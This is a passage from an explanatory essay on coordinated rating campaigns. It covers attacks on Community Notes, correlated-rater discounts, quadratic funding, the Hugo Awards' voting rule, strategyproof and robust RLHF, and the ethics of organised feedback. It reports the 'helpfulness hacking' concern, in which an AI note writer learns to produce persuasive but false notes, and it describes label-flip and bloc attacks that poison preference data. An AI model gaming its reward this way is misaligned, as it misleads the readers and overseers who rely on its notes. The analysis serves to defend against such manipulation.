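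Even in the baseline, where all raters were honest and neither side was polarised, the algorithm left between 30 and 40 per cent of the good notes hidden. In a smaller test where every rater rated every note, it missed only 1.3 per cent. Most of the baseline error therefore seems to come from having too few ratings per note, not from bridging itself.

The researchers then added "bad raters", who rated notes down because they recognized them as good. Some did this to every good note, while others targeted only good notes with one political leaning, which is closer to a campaign.

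| Bad raters | Share of raters | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Uncoordinated, against all good notes | About 12% | All good notes hidden |
| Coordinated, against one side's notes | About 20% | All targeted notes hidden, others hardly affected |
| Coordinated, in conditions that ranged from favourable to highly polarised | 5–19% | 90% of targeted good notes hidden |

The helpfulness filter also fails at the 12 per cent level. The filter removes people whose ratings often contradict the final verdicts. When bad raters are rare, they contradict many verdicts, and the filter removes most of them. Once they make up about 12 per cent of raters and misrate every good note, they change so many verdicts that their own ratings start to look accurate.

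The table does not show how many people a campaign would need on X, because the simulation scattered bad raters across the notes much like other raters. Twenty per cent of the 1.15 million raters in the dataset that Truong and colleagues used would be about 230,000 people, but a real group can concentrate on a few notes and supply a large share of the ratings there with far fewer members.

Other features of the simulation might make manipulation look easier than it is. Truong and colleagues picked the bad raters at random from both political sides. Members of a real campaign would mostly come from one side, so the viewpoint term could explain more of their votes. The simulation also focused on the core model and the helpfulness filter, and its ratings included no data on timing or raters' habits, which other checks might use. The simulated bad raters voted against their own judgment, but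 the algorithm would respond in the same way to sincere campaigners who cast the same votes because they found the notes unhelpful.

A sudden fall in the share of notes that appear on one side of politics or one subject could be a sign of a campaign. In the study, as the proportion of coordinated raters rose from zero to more than 20 per cent, the share of targeted notes that appeared fell from about 20 per cent to 1 per cent, while other notes were hardly affected. X could watch for such a fall, but it would need another way to sort notes by political leaning, because Truong and colleagues warn that the model's estimate of this becomes unreliable under attack. A news event that polarised honest raters could also cause a sudden fall, so the fall would be a reason to investigate rather than proof of a campaign.

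### A small number of very active raters

Even without a campaign, a minority of raters supply most of the ratings. Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperactive Minority Alter the Stability of Community Notes*, analysed about 184 million ratings from 2021 to 2025 and found that about 20 per cent of raters supplied 80 per cent of them. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone submits the same number of ratings and approaches 1 if one person submits them all, was 0.78.

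The most active raters were also more partisan. The researchers estimated each person's leaning from how they rated notes on posts by Democrats and Republicans, then divided the raters into ten groups by activity. The distance between the two political camps, relative to the spread within them, was 2.80 in the least active tenth and 4.17 in the most active. This measures rating behaviour, not declared politics, so someone who rates accurately could look partisan if one side's posts deserved more corrections.

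To test how much these raters matter, Nudo and colleagues reran X's algorithm without their ratings. Removing the ten most active raters caused 4,587 of the 152,565 displayed notes, or 3 per cent, to lose their helpful status. Another 7,768 notes lost their "not helpful" status. With 10,000 people removed, the set of notes rated "not helpful" overlapped with the original set by only 69 per cent. That result is less dramatic than the paper makes it sound, because it describes these 10,000 people as about 0.007 per cent of raters when they are about 0.77 per cent of 1.3 million.

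Nudo and colleagues conclude that outcomes often depend on a few dozen people. "Often" overstates a change of 3 per cent, although it is still remarkable that ten people among 1.3 million could affect thousands of notes. The researchers also lifted the lock that normally freezes a note's status after two weeks. On the live site, most notes older than that would have kept their status whatever happened to the raters.

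Part of the change may come from having fewer ratings, regardless of who gave them. In the earlier example, a note with twelve unanimous ratings scores exactly 0.40, and losing any one of them lowers it to 0.385. Removing the same number of ratings at random would show how much of the 3 per cent comes from this effect. The experiment also does not establish coordination, since ten enthusiasts who have never spoken to each other could have the same effect.

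The study also found that very active raters kept returning to notes on the same authors' posts, which matters for detectors that look for overlapping ratings. The fitted curve for real raters levels off at about 430 different authors, compared with 970 when the researchers shuffled the authors at random. Two people who dislike the same politician will therefore rate many of the same notes without planning to, like the gardeners in the earlier example.

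### Fewer than ten ratings, for about $30

Selvam and colleagues examined the opposite danger, that a group could push a poor note above the threshold. Using real data from January 2025, they estimated that fewer than ten coordinated ratings could lift up to 10.7 per cent of notes with below-median quality scores and at least ten existing ratings above it. Stricter assumptions gave 7.0 per cent. None of the notes that the algorithm had already scored as clearly unhelpful could be moved with so few ratings.

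They estimate the cost at about $30.50 per note: $30 for ten phone-verified accounts at $3 a month each, and 50 cents for the ratings. The estimate leaves out waiting time, although Nudo and colleagues report that an account must be at least six months old to join the programme. As on Arena, a movement with willing members would avoid most of this cost.

These figures apply to the core score before the other safeguards. The simulation also left out other people's reactions. On the live site, a poor note that suddenly appears under a popular post will attract new ratings and may lose its status again. A group that reused the same accounts across notes would also become easier for correlated-rater detection to find. The result therefore shows that bridging alone isn't enough, but not that someone could manipulate the live site for $30.

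X introduced the check based on requested ratings in response to this work. Selvam and colleagues calculate that if X asked a random 1 per cent of raters, a manipulator would need 100 times as many accounts, raising their cost from $30 to about $3,000. The check should also limit a sincere campaign of 1,000 people, since X would ask only about ten of them. It would be less effective if campaigners answered X's requests more readily than other people, as they may well do.

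The researchers' connections to X affect how much weight each part of the paper deserves. Besides the four employees, the lead author interned on the Community Notes team. They had little reason to exaggerate a weakness in their own product, and anyone can check the result against the public code and data. Their account of the safeguards needs more caution. The hundredfold increase comes from a simple cost model, not from a count of manipulated notes that the check stopped.

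Meta adopted X's algorithm for Facebook, Instagram and Threads in 2025, and published about 6 per cent of proposed notes. According to Laprevotte, Meta concluded that its system was still too slow and too vulnerable to manipulation to extend to more countries. Fixing one problem tends to worsen the other, because almost every safeguard against manipulation makes a note wait for more ratings.

### When ratings of notes train the writer

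If a developer trains an AI writer on these ratings, a hidden note affects more than the post it was meant to correct. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025) proposes doing this in three steps. A reward model predicts how several kinds of rater would judge a draft. The system combines the predictions into an expected quality score, using the same bridging idea. Training then makes the writer more likely to produce drafts with high expected scores. Three of the researchers work on Community Notes at X.

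A bloc's ratings could enter at the first step. Suppose an AI could write two equally accurate notes, one about a celebrity and one about a war. People on both sides approve of the first, which scores 0.48. Four members of a bloc reject the second, which scores 0.399, as in the earlier table. An AI trained to raise its scores would learn to write about celebrities, or to word its notes about the war in a way the bloc accepts, so the bloc would influence even notes that its members never rated.

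The incentive to avoid divisive subjects already exists. R Street found that 22.2 per cent of AI notes about celebrities and entertainment appeared under posts, compared with 15.8 per cent of those about politics and 13.2 per cent of those about war and conflict. Li and colleagues also suggest that AI writers could prioritise posts where a note is likely to succeed. This would save raters' time but steer the writers away from subjects where a bloc reliably blocks notes or where honest people can't agree.

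Li and colleagues expect that a writer trained only on the predicted score would end up writing bland, inoffensive notes, so they suggest also rewarding new styles and approaches. They worry too about "helpfulness hacking", in which an AI learns to write notes that persuade both sides but are wrong. Bridging offers little protection against this because it measures whether a note appeals to people who usually disagree. They also propose having one AI attack a note and another defend it before people rate it, which might help raters notice false claims. None of these ideas has been tested against an organised group.

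A developer who trains a reward model on the public data would also have to repeat X's filtering. X's detection runs on public ratings, so the ratings it discounts are still in the public file, and a reward model trained on the whole file would learn from them.

Much of this system would be hard to copy for ordinary chatbot feedback. Community Notes needs many ratings of each item and, in the second round, at least ten ratings from each person. Chatbot feedback usually provides neither. An AI company could meet both conditions by showing a fixed set of answers to a panel of regular raters. If it also chose who rated which answers, it would have an equivalent of X's requested ratings from the start.

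## Scoring rules that limit a bloc without identifying it

When an AI company decides who rates which answers, it weakens an organised group without having to find it. Several other rules have a similar effect because they change how much each rating counts or how the ratings combine. A developer can apply them to everyone without accusing anyone, which helps when it can't tell from the evidence whether a group is running a campaign or simply agrees. Because the rules apply to everyone, most of them affect campaigns and like-minded communities in the same way.

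### Counting correlated raters as fewer people

The effective number of raters is how many independent raters would carry as much information as a group of correlated ones. If each of n ratings has variance s², and any two have correlation r, the variance of their mean is

(s² / n) × (1 + (n − 1)r).

The mean of m independent ratings has variance s²/m. Setting the two equal gives

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

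| Raters | Average correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0 | 200 |
| 200 | 0.01 | 67 |
| 200 | 0.05 | 18 |
| 400 | 0.05 | 19 |
| 200 | 0.5 | 2 |

As a group grows, its effective number approaches a limit of 1/r. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) applies the same formula to a language model that rates an item repeatedly. For the most correlated model, going from ten ratings to twenty raised the effective number only from 1.116 to 1.123. Similarly, recruiting another 200 people would barely raise a campaign's effective number.

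To use this as a scoring rule, a developer needs the correlation between every pair of raters. Each rater's weight is 1 / (1 + the sum of the rater's correlations with all the others), so nobody has to decide who belongs to a group. Suppose 800 independent raters split evenly between answers A and B, and another 200 all choose A. Without weights, A gets 60 per cent. With them, A gets 51.1 per cent if the 200 have an average correlation of 0.05 with one another across all the items they rate.

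But suppose the 200 are nurses who have never met and who all think that one chatbot explains drug doses badly. They lose as much influence as an organised group with the same correlation, and each counts as about an eleventh of a person. Whether that is a mistake depends on what the developer wants to know. If the question has a right answer and the nurses all learned from the same textbook, an error in the book would mislead all of them, so their agreement is weaker evidence than 200 independent opinions. But if the developer is asking what people want, each nurse should count as one person, and counting the 200 as 18 gives the wrong answer.

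*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) similarly distinguishes raters who supply evidence from raters who have authority over the result. A wide range of raters matters more than exact proportions when they supply evidence about harms, but representation is directly a matter of fairness when they have authority.

The best measurements of effective numbers come from AI judges, and they estimate how much independent evidence a group of judges provides. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine language models had an average error correlation of 0.39 and were worth 2.18 independent judges. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges were worth 3.51 independent judges, even when they were unanimous. Both papers measured correlations between errors, which requires reference answers. Political feedback has none, so a developer can measure only correlations between opinions.

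The rule is also sensitive to chance correlations between unrelated raters. Positive and negative correlations cancel out if the developer keeps both. If the developer sets the negative correlations to zero, 1,000 unrelated raters with 20 shared items per pair will appear to have an average correlation of about 0.09 and count as 11 people.

### Coordination discounts in quadratic funding

Quadratic funding, a method of subsidising projects that benefit the public, has the same problem with money at stake. If donors give amounts c₁, c₂ and so on, the project receives

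(√c₁ + √c₂ + …)².

A project that receives $100 from one person gets no subsidy, while a project that receives $1 each from a hundred people gets a subsidy of $9,900, for a total of $10,000. The formula rewards broad support, but it also rewards a group whose members agree to fund one another's projects.

The subsidy is a sum over pairs of donors. An early proposal, *Pairwise coordination subsidies*, reduces each pair's part as the two donors support more of the same projects. It multiplies that part by M / (M + overlap), where M is a constant the designer chooses, so no pair can earn more than a fixed amount however much it gives. In the discussion of the proposal, a reader objected that people who always fund climate projects because they care about climate change would gradually lose influence without ever having coordinated.

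Miller, Weyl and Erichsen (2023), in *Designing Pluralistic Mechanisms for Quadratic Funding*, compared this discount with several others:

| Rule | Finding |
|---|---|
| Pairwise Discounting | Doesn't meet their definition of collusion resistance |
| Cluster Match | Doesn't meet it either |
| Offset Match | Can swallow a donation without raising the project's funding |
| Connection-Oriented Cluster Match | Resists collusion under several technical definitions |
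| Squared Cluster Match and Eigen Match | Promising but less developed |

They acknowledge that the mathematics can't distinguish natural from planned coordination, and they designed the rules to discount both. Gitcoin's *wtf is cluster matching qf* takes the same position for Gitcoin's funding platform. In its example, four employees are real people, not Sybil accounts, but their shared employer is still a reason to give their joint support less weight.

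Gitcoin adopted a connection-oriented rule in late 2023. It takes each pair of social groups, adds up the donations from people who belong to one group but not the other, and pays a subsidy only if both sides gave something. For 100 people who give $1 each and belong to equal groups that don't overlap, the subsidy before Gitcoin scales it to the money available is 100 × (number of groups − 1):

| Groups among the 100 donors | Subsidy |
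|---|---|
| 1 | $0 |
| 2 | $100 |
| 10 | $900 |
| 100 | $9,900 |

*Fair Decisions through Plurality* (Miller, Weyl and Kanich, 2025) reports that 32 of the next 38 funding rounds used this rule or a blend of it with the old one. Those rounds distributed about $4 million of the $4.5 million total. The researchers interviewed eight volunteers who managed rounds, and all eight thought the new rule distributed money better. Half worried that it gave people less reason to take part, since one more donation no longer guaranteed more subsidy.

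One interviewee had seen the rule unfairly penalise people who had independently concluded that the same projects were good. Gitcoin knew little about its donors, so it treated everyone who had funded the same project as a group. The version in use is a second attempt, made after one with stronger mathematical properties failed in practice. These are the designers' own assessments, and there were few interviews, but round managers could have gone back to the old rule and mostly didn't.

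The strength of the discount is adjustable, and a comment in *How Much Does Plural QF Reduce Collusion Compared to Normal QF?* recommended experimenting with it. An AI developer could probably choose a weaker setting than Gitcoin's, because quadratic funding makes coordination unusually profitable. Doubling the number of $1 donors roughly quadruples the subsidy, whereas doubling a small bloc's votes only doubles its effect on an average. *A Case Study in Plural Governance Design* (Miller, Kanich and Weyl, 2024) suggests using the approach for decisions about AI alignment, but the evidence from Gitcoin comes from grants to projects, not ratings of answers.

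### Random assignment, caps and panels

Organisers can increase a bloc's influence by recruiting more members, having each member rate more often, or concentrating their ratings on a few items. Different rules deal with each method. Suppose 2 per cent of the public supports a cause. Supporters are three times as likely to sign up as other people, and each submits four times as many ratings, all on the same 5 per cent of items. They always choose A, while everyone else splits evenly.

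| Rules in force | Bloc's share of ratings on its targets | A's share there |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 92% |
| Everyone submits the same number of ratings | 55% | 78% |
| Random assignment of items | 20% | 60% |
| Both | 6% | 53% |
| Both, with a random sample of the public | 2% | 51% |

Random assignment limits a bloc most because its members can't concentrate their ratings on chosen items. They can still rate more often or sign up in larger numbers, and the rule fails if they can skip items until a target appears. The main drawback for honest raters is that they can't choose subjects they know about, so a developer may get worse ratings of answers about tax law or Welsh grammar.

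Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, give random assignment some theoretical support. They prove that, under certain assumptions, a model trained on pooled preference pairs affects people's welfare as if it answered each question by picking one of that question's raters at random and following their choice. A bloc that supplied 83 per cent of the ratings on a topic would therefore settle 83 per cent of the questions on that topic. If everybody has the same chance of rating every question, no group has extra weight on any subject. The result is a proof rather than a test against a real campaign, and it assumes that a fixed list of features captures what people care about and that users ask the same mix of questions as the raters saw.

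Caps limit how many of one person's ratings count. A strict cap discards many honest ratings on a site like Community Notes, which depends on its most active raters. It also does nothing to limit a movement with many members.

A recruited panel is the only one of these defences that stops a group from gaining influence by signing up in large numbers. The developer invites a random sample and then weights the answers to match the population. If people under 30 are 20 per cent of the public but 10 per cent of a 1,000-person panel, each of them counts as 2 and everyone else as 0.89. This weighting reduces precision. The effective sample size is (Σw)² / Σw², where w is each person's weight, and here it falls from 1,000 to 900.

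Weighting corrects only for traits that the developer measures. If supporters of the cause accept invitations twice as often as other people of the same age, they will make up almost 4 per cent of the panel instead of 2, and weighting by age won't fix this.

Closed panels also exclude people who come forward because they know something unusual. If one person in 5,000 takes a particular drug, a random panel of 1,000 has an 82 per cent chance of including nobody who does. An open call might reach hundreds of them through a patients' group, but a closed panel keeps out that kind of organised response. A developer could run both, using the panel to estimate what the public prefers and the open call to find arguments and errors that the panel missed.

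### The Hugo Awards

The Hugo Awards for science fiction changed their voting rule after an organised minority dominated the ballot. Members of the annual Worldcon convention nominate works, and the most-nominated ones become finalists. In 2015 two groups, the Sad Puppies and the Rabid Puppies, published overlapping lists of works and asked their followers to nominate them. Works from these lists initially took all five places in seven of 17 categories (Quinn and Schneier, 2016, *A Proportional Voting System for Awards Nominations Resistant to Voting Blocs*).

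The slates won because most voters scattered their nominations. In Quinn and Schneier's example, 800 people each nominate about three works from a field of 20, so each work gets between 80 and 160 nominations. Another 200 people all nominate the same five works. Each of those gets 200 nominations, so a fifth of the voters choose every finalist.

The new rule, E Pluribus Hugo, gives each voter one point in each category and eliminates works one at a time:

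1. Each voter's point is split equally among the surviving works that the voter nominated.
2. The two works with the fewest points face each other.
3. The one that fewer people nominated is out.
4. The count repeats until only the required number of finalists remains.

Take 90 voters and two places. A bloc of 30 nominates X and Y. Of the others, 4 nominate X and A, 14 nominate A and B, 11 nominate A and C, 10 nominate B and C, 7 nominate only C, and 14 nominate only D. Under the old rule X and Y win, with 34 and 30 nominations. Under the new one, the points develop like this:

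| Work | Nominations | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 34 | 17 | 17 | 17 | 32 |
| Y | 30 | 15 | 15 | 15 | – |
| A | 29 | 14.5 | 14.5 | 21.5 | 21.5 |
| C | 28 | 17.5 | 17.5 | 22.5 | 22.5 |
| B | 24 | 12 | 12 | – | – |
| D | 14 | 14 | – | – | – |

D loses to B in the first round, and B loses to A in the second. The points from B's supporters then move to A and C, which leaves X and Y with the fewest points, and Y is eliminated. In the last round C loses to A, which has one more nomination. The finalists are X and A, so the bloc, with a third of the voters, gets one of the two places. Nobody had to decide which ballots belonged to the bloc, but 30 friends who honestly loved the same two books would also have lost one of them.

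Quinn and Schneier reran the count for most of the 2015 categories under the new rule. It would have removed one slate finalist in six categories and two in two others, leaving at least one finalist from outside the slates in every category. "That doesn't seem like very much," Schneier conceded in *Analyzing EPH*. In the novelette category, four of the five finalists would still have come from the slates. Only 24 per cent of the other voters had nominated any of the five most popular alternatives, and a proportional rule can't give places to votes scattered over works with no chance of becoming finalists.

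The difference was clearer when they added simulated blocs to the 2014 ballots. If its members all voted for the same nominees, a bloc needed 19 per cent of the voters to take all five places under the old rule and 54 per cent under the new one. To take three places, it needed 10.5 and 26 per cent. They also argue that a bloc whose tastes don't overlap with anyone else's can gain at most one more finalist by carefully dividing its votes than by nominating its favourites.

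The convention's business meeting approved the rule by 186 votes to 62 in 2015. The rule needed a second vote, so the 2016 nominations still used the old one, and the Rabid Puppies again took most of the places. According to Electowiki's *E Pluribus Hugo*, the second vote passed in 2016 and the rule came into use in 2017. *Approval-Based Shortlisting* (2020) found that the rule generally selects works with many nominations and that the winners were always among the seven most-nominated works, which suggests that the rule does little harm to ordinary voters.

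The rule was not the only thing that discouraged slates. In the 2015 final vote, members chose "No Award" in five categories rather than honour a slate finalist. Quinn and Schneier report that no new groups put forward slates in 2016, before the rule was in force, and they see the 2015 backlash as a strong deterrent.

In AI feedback, the closest match is a consultation in which people suggest or support rules and the company picks a shortlist to review. The method doesn't suit single preference pairs, which have only two options and no shortlist places to divide.

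### Training that doesn't reward lying

Some raters exaggerate to get their way. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) call a training method strategyproof if no rater can get a result they like better by misreporting their preferences. They show that existing methods for combining different people's preferences fail this test, and give an example with two raters.

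Suppose that rater 1 cares only about brevity and rater 2 only about sources. Answer A scores 0.5 on both, while answer B scores 0.75 on brevity and 0 on sources. If both raters are honest, A has a total value of 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 and B has 0.75, so the model learns to give A. Now suppose rater 1 pretends to dislike sources as much as they like brevity. A's apparent value to rater 1 falls to 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, which lowers its total to 0.5. B's total is still 0.75, so the model learns to give B, which is shorter, as rater 1 wanted, but has no sources for rater 2. In the worst case, one such rater can make the trained model almost as bad as possible for the group.

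Their remedy replaces the average with a median:

1. Fit a separate reward model to each rater's preference pairs, with one weight for each feature, such as brevity.
2. Work out a range of plausible weights for each rater, since the data are noisy.
3. For each feature, take the median of the raters' weights.
4. Choose the model that does best under the least favourable medians within those ranges.

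If five raters give sources weights of −1, 0, 1, 2 and 3, the mean and the median are both 1. If the last rater claims a weight of 100 instead, the mean rises to 20.4 but the median stays at 1.

The guarantee is approximate because a rater may still gain by lying. The possible gain shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of pairs each person rates, so four times as many ratings halve it. This requires that everyone's ratings cover the relevant features well and that the model can adjust each feature independently. The researchers prove that without such assumptions, any fully strategyproof method can do k times worse than the best possible model in the worst case, where k is the number of raters. With 100 raters, the group might get a hundredth of the possible benefit.

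Even if the assumptions hold, using the median causes some loss. One part of the loss shrinks as more people take part, but another grows in proportion to k/√n, where k is the number of raters and n is the number of ratings from each. If the number of raters doubles, each must give four times as many ratings to keep the second part constant. That might be possible with paid annotators, but not with Arena's visitors, most of whom cast only a few votes.

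The guarantee covers one rater who deviates alone, not a coalition. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe rate a model that can include or omit sources and warnings. A feature's weight counts in a rater's favour if the model includes the feature and against them if it doesn't.

| | Sources | Warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 3 | −1 |
| Ben | −1 | 3 |
| Chloe | −1 | −1 |

If everyone answers honestly, both medians are −1, so the model leaves out both features, and Ana and Ben each get −3 + 1 = −2. If Ana and Ben both claim to want both features, the medians become 3 and each gets 3 − 1 = 2. Ana would lose by trying this alone, because the model would add warnings but still leave out sources. An organised group can arrange this kind of trade.

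A sincere campaign doesn't need to trade or lie, so a ban on profitable lying hardly affects it. Using the median limits its pull in some cases. If a bloc at one extreme makes up 10 per cent of raters, the overall median moves only from the 50th to about the 56th percentile of everyone else. But on a polarised question, that small change in percentile can move the median a long way. If 51 raters have a weight of −1 and 49 have a weight of 1, the median is −1, and adding three people to the smaller side moves it to 1, while the mean stays close to 0.

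Wojtowicz and colleagues seem to contradict this work by proving that ordinary pooled training can be strategyproof, but in their result raters always pick the answer they prefer, so they can't exaggerate. Real raters are less consistent, and someone who would honestly pick an answer 70 per cent of the time can gain influence by picking it every time.

### Robust and pluralistic reward models

Robust training instead assumes that some fraction of the data may be wrong in any way, which includes false ratings coordinated by a coalition. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) uses trimmed estimation, which fits the reward model while leaving out a set fraction of the ratings, those that fit it worst. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) does the equivalent for training without a separate reward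 model. It assumes that an attacker can reverse a limited number of preference pairs, and notes that earlier defences for training on a fixed dataset mostly dealt with random errors.

These methods work poorly when raters sincerely disagree. Like removing outliers, trimming the worst-fitting 10 per cent of ratings could erase an honest minority of about that size. The developer also has to guess in advance what fraction to trim, and will keep part of the attack if the guess is too low or discard more honest ratings if it is too high.

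Pluralistic methods try to include minority views. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes a pipeline that gives every rater a personal reward model, made by mixing a few shared ones, and then combines the raters' preferences with a voting rule. A few preference pairs are enough to estimate a new rater's mix. Submitting 500 ratings therefore makes a rater's vote more accurate without giving it more weight. A campaign can still gain influence by recruiting more raters.

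Standard reward training already contains a voting rule, since its ranking matches the Borda count, according to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026). The Borda count scores an option by how it does against all the others, so supporters can help their favourite by ranking its closest rival last. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) concludes that developers should choose sampling and aggregation methods that withstand raters who know the rule.

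Other methods protect whoever does worst. MaxMin-RLHF learns a reward model for each group and improves the result for the least satisfied group. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, found that it performs poorly when that group is a minority, and raised win rates by up to 20 per cent by learning traits that the groups share. Wojtowicz and colleagues propose a floor below which no rater's welfare may fall. Ordinary training on preferences from 2,387 people who had compared chatbot answers left some of them worse off than random answers would have. The floor prevented this but lowered average welfare.

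Such protection could give a bloc an advantage. If the software treats a campaign's members as a separate group and they appear to be the most dissatisfied, the method will put them first. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that a single rater can manipulate MaxMin-RLHF by misreporting. A sincere group that hates the current answers would get the same priority without misreporting.

### Which rule suits which channel

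Which scoring rules a developer can use depends mostly on whether raters have lasting accounts, how much each one rates, and who picks the items. Chatbot feedback limits the choice most. *Users as Annotators* (2025) argues that contracts, performance tests and questions with known answers are all infeasible with ordinary anonymous users. None of the pairings below comes from a trial against a real campaign.

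| Feedback channel | Most suitable rule | What a bloc can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs ratings in a chatbot | Cap each account's influence on each topic, and ask randomly chosen users for ratings | Bring in many real users |
| Public leaderboard | Cap votes per person, and keep choosing the models at random | Agree on prompts and on a style to favour |
| Paid preference pairs | Random assignment, with a separate reward model for each rater | Get members hired |
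| Open consultation that produces a shortlist | One divisible vote per person, with elimination as in the Hugos | Win a share of places in line with its turnout |
| Consultation meant to measure public opinion | Random panel weighted to the population | Accept invitations more often than others |
| Public ratings of AI-written notes | Bridging, with a check against requested ratings | Block notes by withholding one side's approval |
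| Factual judgments by experts | Discount for correlated errors | Repeat a shared mistake at reduced weight |

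## Which defences are ethically defensible

A cap on ratings treats everyone alike, but a developer who discounts, merges or removes a suspected group's ratings has to be able to justify that to the group's members. Whether those members did anything wrong depends on what the developer wanted from its raters. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, by Steve Coyne of the University of Toronto, describes three roles for raters: they can extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to consider, supply evidence, or have some authority of their own over how the system behaves.

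### What raters are for

OpenAI's InstructGPT project, an early use of RLHF, is one of Coyne's examples of extension. The researchers said they were aligning the model to their own preferences. They wrote the instructions, answered annotators' questions about hard cases, and selected annotators partly by how often they agreed with the researchers. An annotator on such a project who follows an advocacy group's guide departs from the instructions, whether or not anyone else does the same. The company can overrule those ratings without further argument because it wanted only its own view applied. Chatbot users who press thumbs-down usually haven't been given instructions, so they aren't departing from any.

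When raters supply evidence about facts, coordination does harm by making their judgements less independent. Suppose 101 people judge whether an answer about a drug dose is correct, and each is right 60 per cent of the time. If they judge independently, the majority is right about 98 per cent of the time. If 21 of them copy one guide that is also right 60 per cent of the time, the majority is right only about 71 per cent of the time. The guide would have to be right about 97 per cent of the time to bring the majority back to 98 per cent. A medical association might be that accurate about drug doses, but few advocacy groups could be on a disputed question.

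Raters can also provide evidence of what a community thinks, such as whether people find a joke offensive. Campaign members who answer honestly give accurate evidence about themselves. Treating them as typical of everybody else is a mistake, which the developer can correct with a better sample instead of penalising them.

Coyne compares raters who have authority to a "mini-legislature" whose decisions give the developer a reason to act even if it disagrees. Real legislators form parties and vote together, so coordination between such raters may be legitimate. But Coyne argues that raters have this authority only if they are selected randomly or to represent the population, and probably only if the developer has consented to it. People who answer an open call select themselves, so they are more like petitioners, whether or not they organise. They are entitled to be heard, but the developer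 doesn't have to do what they ask.

Coyne recommends leaving a chatbot's tone mainly to its designers, treating a drug dose as a matter of evidence, and giving the public authority over whether a chatbot should take a stance on a political controversy. If he is right, thumbs ratings are a poor way to settle the political questions that attract campaigns, because nobody chose the raters to represent the public.

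Few feedback buttons come with an explanation of what the ratings are for. Coyne warns that when instructions are vague, some annotators guess at company policy while others give their own views. A developer who never asked raters for independent judgments has weak grounds to complain when they don't provide them.

### The case for organised raters and the case against

A single rating has almost no effect, and people with little individual influence usually get heard by joining with others, as workers do in unions and residents do in petitions. Suppose that one user in 2,000 is deaf, and a chatbot keeps describing sign language as a simplified form of English. Ordinary feedback will barely reflect the problem, because few hearing users will notice it. An appeal by a deaf people's association might bring in a thousand ratings from the people who know most about the subject, but a ban on organising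 would block that appeal and help the error persist.

Unorganised feedback isn't neutral either, because it gives more weight to people with time to spare. A similar debate about mass comments to US government agencies has gone on for years. A writer for the Center for Progressive Reform argued that agencies should take these comments more seriously as expressions of public views, and saw their growing volume as a sign of "the public's hunger to participate in government".

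The strongest objection to organised rating is that a campaign can change the answers every user receives, including those who took no part, and most users will never learn that it happened. Both sides in an election know the date and can campaign, but no developer announces a vote before training on thumbs ratings. The economist Mancur Olson also argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups with a strong interest organise more easily than large groups whose members each have little at stake. Organised feedback might therefore help an industry against its customers more often than it helps deaf users.

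Defenders can reply that opponents are free to organise too. That is fair for a public consultation, but not for private chats, where opponents can't see the campaign. Critics can reply that the deaf people's association could send the developer a report instead of a thousand ratings. That works only if users have more than a thumbs button and someone at the company reads such reports and acts on them.

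Much of the disagreement over organised feedback disappears when the organising is open. A developer who receives a petition with a thousand signatures can weigh its argument, and opponents can answer it. If the same thousand people submit ratings that pass for independent judgments, they may shift the reward model without anyone having considered their case. Organising is therefore easier to defend in a consultation than in ratings that feed directly into training. A developer who wants to discourage coordinated ratings should offer groups a way to make their case openly.

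### Forged names and form letters

In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) repealed its net neutrality rules, which had barred internet providers from slowing or blocking websites. About 18 million of the roughly 22 million public comments the FCC received were fake, according to the New York Attorney General's 2021 report. Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021) describes how both sides produced them. An industry-funded group hired six companies to collect comments in favour of repeal by offering prizes such as gift cards. Instead, the companies made up responses and attached real people's names without their consent. A 19-year-old student used software to submit 7.7 million comments under fake names in support of the rules, and another 1.6 million supporting comments came from a source investigators couldn't identify. Slightly more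 than half of the fake comments supported the rules.

These comments were fake because the people named on them didn't exist or hadn't agreed to them, regardless of what the comments said or how similar they were. The Living Library's *Mass, Computer-Generated, and Fraudulent Comments* summarises a report by Steven Balla and colleagues that makes the same distinction. In a mass comment campaign, an organisation arranges for people to send large numbers of identical or nearly identical comments. A "malattributed" comment carries the name of someone who did not submit it. Free Press, an advocacy group, joined others in urging agencies not to treat mass campaign comments like malattributed ones.

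In 2021, the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal advisory body, recommended that agencies "welcome" identical comments as a single comment with many signatures, according to Next TV's *FCC Gets Federal Direction on Handling Bogus, Mass Comments*. An AI company could treat an organised response to its consultation the same way, reading the argument once and recording how many people had signed.

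The industry's original plan is harder to judge than the forgeries. If the six companies had done their job, real people would have agreed to every comment, some in exchange for a gift card. The comments would not have been forged, but the campaign would still have deceived people about who was behind it. Next TV's *New York AG Report Slams Broadband Net Neutrality Campaign* quotes the report's finding that the campaign was meant to create the appearance of widespread grassroots opposition and give the FCC "cover" for the repeal. The broadband companies had broken no laws, although the report said their conduct raised "serious concerns". *New York Attorney General* (Arbel, 2021) reports that the investigation did lead to fines of $4.4 million. In AI feedback, the nearest equivalent is a group of sincere raters with a hidden organiser. The raters' views still deserve consideration, but the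 developer and the public also need to know who paid for the campaign.

### Platform rules for real accounts

Social media companies disagree about whether real people may act together. Meta's rule against "coordinated inauthentic behaviour" depends on deception, mainly using fake accounts to mislead others about who is behind a network. In 2021 the company also began to act against brigading, in which people, including those using real accounts, work together to harass or silence others with masses of comments or posts. Reddit is stricter about votes, and has listed joining a group that votes together as a form of vote manipulation, even if each member has only one account.

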